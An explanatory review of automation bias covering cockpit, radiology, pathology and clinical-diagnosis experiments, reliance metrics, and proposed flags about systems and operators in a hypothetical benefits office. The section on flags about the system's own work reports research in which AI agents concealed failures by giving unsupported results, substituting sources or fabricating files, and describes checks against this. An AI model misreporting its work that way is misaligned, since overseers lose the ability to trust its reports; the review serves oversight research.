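# Automation bias and whether automated systems can flag their own errors to human operators

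## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with an automated system to rely on its output, or its lack of output, instead of checking other available evidence. In the standard example, from 1992, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots in a cockpit simulator an engine fire and an automated checklist that recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of the pilots followed the faulty recommendation, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Because some pilots chose the wrong engine even without automation, only the difference between the groups can be attributed to the automated checklist.

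The pilots here are operators, meaning people who use, check or supervise an automated system's output and can overrule it. Radiologists who read mammograms with software suggestions are also operators, as are soldiers at missile consoles. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the Patriot operators had acted on the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

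One proposed remedy is for the system to warn the operator with a flag. A flag is any signal that a particular output, or a pattern of decisions, may be wrong. Whether it can help depends on what goes wrong when the operator uses the system.

### Two kinds of error, and three things that are not automation bias

A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as the pilots did with the checklist. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it. For example, a pilot makes an omission error when an aircraft on autopilot drifts from its planned altitude without an alert and the pilot does not correct it, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

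Both definitions assume that evidence against the automation was available to the operator. Jovchevski and colleagues make this part of the concept. For them, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction has made an error but has not shown automation bias if nothing in the cockpit contradicted the instruction. They also exclude operators whose workload made checking unreasonable. Automation bias is therefore harder to diagnose from an accident report than people tend to assume, because someone has to establish what the operator could realistically have seen.

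Complacency, a related concept, is reduced monitoring of an automated system, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Researchers usually measure it as poorer detection of malfunctions under automation than under manual control. Automation bias occurs in the operator's decisions, when the operator acts on the system's output or fails to act without it. The two overlap heavily in omission errors.

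Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that either can occur without the other. A person may, for example, have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software predicts behaviour well but preferred to use it anyway because it lowered the personal and professional risk attached to their decisions. Their deference came from institutional incentives rather than automation bias.

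Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people discount or override an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms them. Any cure for automation bias risks causing algorithm aversion. The goal of most of this research is now appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, case by case.

### From Bainbridge to the attention account

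Concern about people's role in automated work is older than the term "automation bias". In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves the operator to monitor the system and do whatever the designers could not automate. The monitoring is exhausting, and operators lose practice in the skills they need in a rare emergency. The irony is that they need more training than before.

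Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka tested this worry in experiments during the 1990s, using machines that also gave advice. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on four years of that work, describes a test of whether people are less vigilant with an aid than without one. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed action, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Skitka told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always right.

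Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with the aid missed 2.44, or about 41%. (Skitka's discussion reports 65% accuracy for the aided group on these events, but 2.44 misses in six is 59% accuracy.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six. Because both groups faced the same events on the same instruments, general inattention cannot explain the difference in omission errors. There is no such comparison for commission errors, because the students without the aid received no wrong instructions.

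In the published experiment, students with an automated aid gave 88.67 correct responses in 100, against 83.68 for students working alone. The aid introduced new errors, but it prevented more than it caused. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the experiment as a warning about cockpit design.

The students underestimated the aid but followed it anyway. They guessed that it caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%. Students who felt that the aid made their responses more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges, tended to make more errors of both kinds.

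Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction made a difference to omission or commission errors. The "Verify" result is perhaps the earliest that bears directly on warnings. A prompt that appears beside right and wrong instructions alike gives the operator no way to know which ones to check. Compared with ordinary training, teaching students about both kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

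Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots rather than students in a study published in 1998. The pilots flew aircraft with "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials. Telling them that they would be held accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a post hoc analysis and may only show that careful pilots tend to feel more accountable. The pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present, so an operator's report of having checked is poor evidence that they did.

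In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a single explanation of complacency and automation bias, centred on attention. An operator with several tasks attends to the ones that seem to need it, and a reliable automated task seems to need little. Each period without a failure makes it seem safer to give the task less attention, a process known as learned carelessness. When the system does fail, the operator may not be looking at the instrument that would reveal the failure, or may look at it without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey listed conditions that strengthen the bias, including aids that recommend a specific action instead of supporting analysis, and a lack of feedback about the system's confidence in each case.

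Divided attention is probably not the whole explanation. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, found automation bias in people with only one task to do, such as interpreting a computer-read electrocardiogram. Parasuraman and Manzey themselves noted that there was little evidence on whether people who make commission errors neglect contrary information or see it and give it too little weight.

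### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when the operator follows the system without consulting the evidence that contradicts it, and strong when the operator knows that evidence and follows the system anyway. Their example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. One proposed explanation for the commission errors is that students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

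*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment cited as evidence of the strong form of automation bias. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate shown to them. The researchers scored each answer by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 67 of the 560 assisted answers, the expert crossed the threshold to agree with the AI system. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, or 7% of all assisted answers, replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

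Some of the 38 changes could be chance variation toward the AI system's answer. Estimates of this kind vary on repetition even when nobody offers advice, and after two weeks an expert may not remember the first answer. The experiment had no control group that answered twice without advice.

A 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues, also described by Jovchevski and colleagues, is better evidence that the strong form exists. Players judged from a stranger's record whether that stranger would cooperate in a money game, and then received advice. Among players who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect.

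Deferring to a better judge can be sensible, especially for someone unsure of their own answer. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that overtrust depends on whether reliance exceeds what the system's real performance warrants, not on how confident the operator is. They imagine a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy, then defers to a scoring system despite knowing that its data underrepresent people with that kind of income. Their account seems right for the loan officer, who ignored a specific reason to discount the system. But a switch from a right answer to a wrong one isn't necessarily a symptom of bias, because an operator who defers to a system that is usually better will sometimes lose a correct answer and may still be following the best policy available.

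A warning that gets an operator to look at the altimeter may correct the weak form of automation bias. In the strong form, the operator has already looked, so the warning has to change how much weight they give the system's output.

### Measuring reliance

Most current experiments use a design from the psychology of advice-taking, in which a person answers a question alone, sees the system's answer, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed, nearly all of which tested novices. Since the experimenter knows the correct answer, each case can be classified by whether the person's first answer, the system's answer, and the person's final answer were right. The table below gives invented numbers for one operator who judges whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture.

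| First answer | System's output | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 56 |
| wrong | right | right | 15 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 9 |
| right | wrong | right | 6 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 6 |

(Two further patterns are possible, in which a person abandons an answer that the system has just confirmed. This operator never does.)

The operator and the system initially disagree in 38 cases, and the operator switches to the system's answer in 23 of them, a switch rate of 61%. The system is wrong in 20 cases and the operator gives the same wrong answer in 14, so over-reliance is 70%. The system is right in 80 cases and the operator rejects its answer in 9, so under-reliance is 11%. The operator starts with 70 right answers and finishes with 77.

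The final answer matches the system's in 85 cases, and it is tempting to read such a high figure as a sign of bias. But a second operator who accepted all 80 correct outputs and only 5 of the wrong ones would also agree 85 times, and would finish with 95 right answers. A third who accepted all 20 wrong outputs and 65 of the correct ones would agree exactly as often and finish with 65. If *s* is the share of outputs that are right, *o* the rate of over-reliance and *u* the rate of under-reliance, then

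agreement = *s*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *s*)*o*.

The agreement rate and the system's accuracy are not enough to determine how often staff accept correct recommendations and how often they accept incorrect ones. If field data show that staff accept 85% of a system's recommendations, their supervision could be excellent or very poor.

In 6 of the 14 cases counted as over-reliance, the operator had already made the system's mistake before seeing its output, so the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed counting only cases where the operator's first answer and the advice differ. In the 14 cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the operator kept the right answer 6 times, a rate of 43%, which they call relative self-reliance. In the 24 cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the operator switched to the advice 15 times, a rate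 of 63%, which they call relative AI reliance. Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a cause and so invites remedies, such as training, that do not address every cause. It is safer to treat the term as a description of the operator's final answers.

Even a correctly measured over-reliance rate should be reported with the final score. Someone who accepted every output unread would show 100% over-reliance but still get 80 answers right, three more than the operator in the table. Skitka's aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses, about as many as the 88 they would have got by always following the aid.

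When answers are numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

The weight a person gives to advice can be measured by how far they move from their first estimate toward the system's, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it outright. A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees 40% from the software and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51 using a version of this measure limited to values from 0 to 1. Like the switch rate, it measures how much the advice influenced people, but not whether that influence was good.

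None of these measures captures omission errors like those Skitka's students made, because the system gives an answer in every case and the question itself alerts the person that there is something to judge. To count omission errors, an experimenter needs a continuous task, events that the system does not report, and a comparison group that works without the system.

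## Experiments in which the machine's errors carry no warning

A flag is useful only if operators do better with it than without it. These experiments tested people without one. Wrong outputs looked exactly like right ones, so people could find an error only by checking the output against the case itself. Most of the experiments come from medicine, where researchers can take scans and case histories with established answers and mix false suggestions with true ones.

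### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. The researchers chose a suggested category for every image and presented it as the suggestion of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

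Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily influenced to choose a category that was too high. The very experienced group had only five radiologists, compared with 11 in each of the other groups, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

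RSNA, the publisher, describes the inexperienced readers' accuracy as falling from almost 80% to less than 20% in its press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The 80% is their accuracy with correct suggestions, and nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions. Some of the 60-point gap therefore reflects help from the correct suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones. If these readers would have got 60% right on their own (an invented figure), the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and the correct ones raised it by 20.

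Two smaller studies had the same people read with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both ways. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. These are omission errors, and here the comparison with unaided reading does show harm. The researchers deliberately included more AI errors in the test set than a screening clinic would encounter.

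The other study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, concerned false alarms. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variant, such as a slight widening where one artery branches from another, as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

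Experience reduced the effect in the mammography study and apparently removed it in the aneurysm study, although thirty readings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect on very experienced readers. The tasks also differed. Readers in the aneurysm study had to dismiss a mark at a particular place on the scan, which a specialist can do by looking there. A wrong BI-RADS category doesn't direct the reader to a particular place, although the mammography system did offer a heatmap.

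### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Sánchez suggests that a complete diagnosis written in fluent prose by a language model is harder to check than a mark on a scan, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis independently. No trial has tested that explanation directly, but one has tested what happens when the model's diagnosis is wrong.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan. The 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

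Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning. According to the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

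These averages understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because the flawed group received correct recommendations in half of its cases. If the whole difference arose in the three altered cases, it was about 28 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% were unaffected, the difference among those who consulted it was about 40 points. This rough calculation suggests that the effect was closer to the mammography result than the headline figure implies.

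As in the mammography experiment, every physician in the trial could get advice, so the trial shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice but cannot show that it is worse than none. The trial also provides little evidence of the course's value. As Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the errors without eliminating them.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 participants (59 nurses and nine physicians) read 21 short cases and accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points accordingly.

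Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or 50%, and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones, or 16.5%. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the acceptance rate among decisions people made may be somewhat higher. Participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but the lower average could come entirely from the recommendations they rejected. It is therefore not enough to establish the strong form of automation bias, in which people sense something is wrong and accept the advice anyway.

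Another reason for caution about the 50% is that nurses do not usually diagnose patients independently, and Choudhury and colleagues did not set out to test whether participants could. Someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis without the knowledge to recognize the mistake has made an error, but the error is not automation bias under the definition that requires contrary evidence to be available.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors evidence against an AI's classifications one patient at a time. They recruited 120 doctors through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies, and analysed the answers of the 105 who passed two control questions. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because in both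 groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and then saw the result.

The doctors treated 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to realise it.

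Because the doctors followed the labels, the average doctor also left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover without treatment. The doctors could still have compared the 27 or so they treated in that group with the 17 or so they treated in the other, who recovered at the same rate. But no doctors saw the patients without labels, or with labels from a human colleague, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of trust in AI from that of the ordinary difficulty of learning from scattered cases.

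### Experts who kept their own view

Other results point towards too little reliance. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, some with conventional resources only and some with access to GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

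Goh and colleagues proposed several explanations, including poor prompting and a tendency to dismiss correct suggestions that contradicted a first impression, but did not test them. The results may differ from those of the trial in Pakistan partly because Qazi and colleagues supplied finished recommendations, whereas Goh's physicians had to question the model themselves. If dismissing correct suggestions is the main explanation, a flag that only made physicians more suspicious would make things worse.

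The pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues also relied little on the AI by one measure, since they seldom crossed the 25% threshold to agree with it. The researchers concluded that the experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimate. Yet on average the experts moved about halfway towards the AI's number. An expert can do this without crossing the threshold, for example by going from 60% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 40%.

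The 7% rate of automation bias in that experiment is less reassuring than it looks beside the 60-point gap in mammography, because it is calculated from a total that includes assessments where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The invented X-ray reader in the previous section would score 8% on this measure, despite giving up 8 of the 14 right answers that the system contradicted. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies using the same measure found rates between 6% and 11%.

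The pathology experiment is unusual because its errors came from a working model and were not planted. The researchers trained the model on one collection of breast-cancer images, then applied it to images from that collection and two others. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, as a real product might in a hospital whose slides differ from its training data.

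The experts' estimates improved even with a model this unreliable. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. Experts abandoned a right answer for a wrong one 19 times in each condition, but the time limit seemed to make those errors larger. They averaged 27.8 points from the true percentage under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less, as did those more confident in their unaided estimates, although the second relationship was weak.

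### When objecting takes more work

Outside medicine, the largest of these experiments involved checking data. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people on Prolific to compare ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions with tables from company reports. Above each table, participants saw a figure "according to the AI" and were asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written all the figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in the same task.

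The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers scored everyone on the remaining seven, four of which were wrong. Half the participants also had to type in the right figure whenever they objected to one. Half could earn a bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth.

Having to type a correction made people object less often. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but did not differ in a regression that took account of other characteristics. Any procedure that makes overruling a system laborious, such as a form asking for reasons, could have the same effect, though the balance of gains and losses would depend on how often the system was wrong.

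Neither the bonus nor the first three figures had a meaningful effect. The result for the figures counts against the idea that a few early successes are enough to make people careless. But three examples may be too few, and the attention account concerns much longer experience with a reliable machine.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Only 21% of participants properly handled a correct figure that required similar knowledge to recognise. Participants had the rules on screen. Some may have trusted the AI instead of reading them, but participants also rejected a correct figure, which suggests that many didn't understand the rules.

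Beck and colleagues also found that, among participants whose attitude to AI had been surveyed a week earlier, those who viewed it less favourably were more accurate. These sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Scepticism helps in a test where four out of seven figures are wrong. Suppose that a sceptical annotator catches 75% of wrong figures and rejects 30% of correct ones, while a trusting annotator catches 65% and rejects 20%. On the seven scored tables, the sceptic would average 73% and the trusting annotator 71%. If only one figure in 20 were wrong, the sceptic would average 70% and the trusting annotator 79%. An employer who hired sceptics because of this experiment could therefore end up with worse data.

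The link between attitudes and reliance is not consistent either. In the experiment with fictitious patients, Vinas and colleagues expected doctors with a more positive view of AI to follow the labels more closely when deciding whom to treat, but found no significant relationship.

### Whether the adviser has to be a machine

In most of these experiments, everyone received advice that supposedly came from an AI, so the results could reflect how people treat advice in general. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos compared AI advice with human advice in an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, published in June 2026. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account from Megalokonomou's university, the researchers showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. They told some teachers that a fellow teacher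 had assigned the grade and others that an AI system had.

Teachers were less likely to correct a grade that was too harsh if they thought an AI had given it. They corrected grades that were too generous at similar rates whoever had supposedly given them. Megalokonomou attributes the difference to people taking strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

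Monash Business School reports the effect as a 22% widening of the "grading fairness gap" but does not define the gap. It would be wrong to read the figure as the share of teachers who deferred to the AI, or as a percentage-point fall in the correction rate. The study also included no correct grades, so it cannot show whether the teachers who challenged a harsh grade could tell that it was wrong or simply preferred to mark generously.

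In other experiments, the effect of the label varied. In the cooperation game by Klingbeil and colleagues, advice attributed to an AI changed players' choices, but the same advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The tasks differ so much that a single explanation is unlikely to cover all three results. For example, physicians are used to taking a colleague's opinion seriously, whereas players in a money game have little reason to think that another person can read a stranger better than they can.

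This dispute affects the choice of remedy. If people defer because they think machines are especially competent, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI might help. If they would defer just as much to a human consultant, they need information about the case at hand, because they cannot tell whether the advice is good.

### Planted errors and real error rates

Researchers have to make the system wrong far more often than anyone would tolerate in a product to get enough errors to study in an hour. The table below compares participants' scores in three of the experiments with the scores they would have achieved by accepting every output. The mammography scores are calculated from the published percentages for right and wrong suggestions, and the clinicians' score from their counts of accepted and rejected recommendations.

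| Experiment | Wrong outputs | Score from accepting everything | Score achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 12 of 40 | 70% | 62% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 12 of 40 | 70% | 71% |
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of 7 | 43% | 66–68% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 | 48% | 66% |

The annotators and the clinicians missed many errors but still did much better than they would have by accepting everything. If only 5% of the recommendations had been wrong, and the clinicians had still accepted half the wrong ones and rejected 16.5% of the right ones, they would have handled about 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 95% for someone who accepted everything. The checking that helped in the experiment would therefore have made decisions worse in a clinic with a system that accurate.

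Clinicians would probably behave differently with a system that was nearly always right. People who see an error in every second case have reason to stay alert, and Choudhury and colleagues also told participants about each error immediately. With a more reliable system, clinicians would presumably reject fewer correct recommendations but also catch a smaller share of the wrong ones, so these experiments could understate how many errors operators miss in daily work.

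Planting errors can also distort the result the other way. The researcher decides how plausible each error is, and in the emissions experiment that choice moved the share caught from 31% to 82%. A radiologist will ignore an absurd suggestion, so a researcher who wants to measure deference has an incentive to make the false suggestions believable. A catch rate therefore depends as much on the errors as on the people, and there is no reason to expect a single figure for automation bias to hold across tasks.

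The participants are another source of doubt. Choudhury and colleagues recruited through a paid online panel and did not verify participants' professional credentials. Vinas and colleagues relied on Prolific's filter for doctors and two further questions about participants' work. Neither these participants nor the specialists in the radiology and pathology experiments had a patient who could be harmed. Random assignment still makes comparisons within a study informative. If annotators on Prolific object less often when they have to type a correction, the requirement caused the reduction, but the size of the effect may differ among salaried auditors.

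The best check on the laboratory results is the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews. In real screening, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. If they were overlooking large numbers of cancers that the AI missed, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18% in that rate, but a large hidden harm is unlikely, at least for this system in this programme.

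This is consistent with the eye-tracking experiment, in which readers' sensitivity dropped from 71% to 39% on cases the AI missed. Suppose an AI misses ten of every hundred cancers. With a drop of that size, readers would find about three fewer of those ten, but they could easily make up for that by finding more of the ninety that the AI marks. The overall result would improve, but three women would have a missed cancer that a radiologist working alone would have found.

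## Proposals for systems that report on themselves and on their operators

The people in those experiments had no indication of which outputs to check. Some proposals would have the system provide one by marking doubtful outputs or reporting failed tasks. Others would have it report on the operator, for example by flagging that someone now approves every recommendation within seconds.

In a hypothetical benefits office, 20 officers each decide 100 applications a month, after an automated tool reads each application and recommends granting or refusing it. (All figures for this office are invented.) The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists such tools as high-risk under EU law because they can seriously affect people's livelihoods and fundamental rights. The table below sorts the flags this office could use by what they report.

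| What the flag reports | Data the system needs | Who receives it | What a person could not see unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The system:** low confidence in one output | A score for each output, checked against past cases with known answers | The officer deciding the case | That two equally firm recommendations rest on evidence of different strength |
| A case it declines to answer | The same score with a cut-off, or a rule for unfamiliar cases | An officer, who decides without a recommendation | That the case is unlike those the tool was built on |
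| A failed attempt | A log of every step, including failed searches | The officer and whoever maintains the tool | That a complete-looking file contains a guess |
| A pattern of errors | Months of outputs, with correct answers for at least a sample | The manager and the tool's developer | An error rate too small to notice in one officer's cases |
| **The operator:** disagreement with one decision | The officer's decision and the tool's output | The officer | That the tool reached a different answer, if the officer decided first |
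| Approving everything, or deciding ever faster | Acceptance rates, review times, results on planted errors | The officer, and perhaps a manager | A gradual change in the officer's own habits |
| Treating like cases differently | Decisions and case details over a long period | The officer or a reviewer | A comparison with cases long forgotten or decided by colleagues |

Who should receive a report depends on their role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from those "on the loop", who step in on exceptions, and those "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall performance. An officer reviewing a file can use a low-confidence mark immediately. A monthly error rate is of little use to that officer but could lead a manager to suspend the tool for one group of applicants.

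### Flags about the system's own work

Suppose the tool uses identical wording to recommend refusing two applicants. One has a salary far above the limit, and the other is self-employed with an income that varies monthly. A confidence flag would mark the second refusal as uncertain. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe a variant in which the system explains only its top answer when its confidence is high and explains the alternatives when it is low. They also note that reliable measures of uncertainty are harder to compute for large language models than for earlier predictive systems.

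The tool could instead make no recommendation for the self-employed applicant and pass the file to an officer. The officer would then have no recommendation to be swayed by, but would have to do the whole assessment. If the tool declined 30% of applications, an officer who handles 100 a month would have 30 full assessments to do, so setting the cut-off is partly a staffing decision. The European Commission places tools that only indicate who should assess an application outside the high-risk category for benefits. An eligibility tool that declined its hardest cases would presumably remain in the high-risk category, because it would still evaluate the rest.

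Disclosing failures matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. Suppose an agent has to fetch an applicant's income from the tax authority. If the connection fails and the agent enters last year's figure instead, the officer still sees a completed form. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for ones they could not reach, or fabricating files. The paper proposes comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. It also suggests giving the agent impossible tasks, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it reports the problem.

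People who work on individual cases can all miss a pattern of errors. Suppose a tool is usually wrong in 6% of applications, but this month it is wrong in 15% of those from self-employed people. An officer who sees ten of these applications can expect one or two errors. That is weak evidence of a problem, because even at the usual rate an officer would see at least two errors in about one month in eight. But across the office, 200 such applications would contain about 30 errors instead of the usual 12, which would almost never happen by chance.

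Someone still has to find out which outputs were wrong. Appeals reveal some wrongful refusals but few wrongful grants, because people who receive money seldom appeal. The office would need officers to reassess a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's recommendations.

People may disagree about whether some patterns count as errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring tool whose developer promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the promise, but the employer may still judge the selection fair. With numbers this small, inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. A much larger sample could rule out chance, but someone would still have to decide whether the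 difference was unfair.

The office also needs to examine its officers' final decisions, because a tool can change how people decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

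### Flags about the operator

The simplest flag about an operator appears when an officer's decision differs from the tool's recommendation. If the officer has already seen the recommendation, the flag adds no information and only prompts the officer to reconsider. It could also discourage justified objections, just as Beck and colleagues' participants objected less when they had to type a correction. The flag does not appear when an officer follows a wrong recommendation, because there is no disagreement.

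A disagreement flag is more useful when the officer decides first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that operators record their own view before seeing an agent's, which prevents the agent's answer from anchoring theirs and leaves a record for later analysis. An officer who overlooked a dependent child in the file would then learn that the tool had counted one. But the officer would have to assess every application in full, losing much of the time saving that justified buying the tool.

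Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. Their position paper applies Bainbridge's "irony of automation" to AI agents. They argue that supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires. They want employers to measure the quality of oversight through three kinds of signal:

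- **Time.** Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, or officers spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones.
- **Overrides.** The operator disagrees with the agent less and less often.
- **Evidence-seeking.** The operator no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. This measure is their own proposal.

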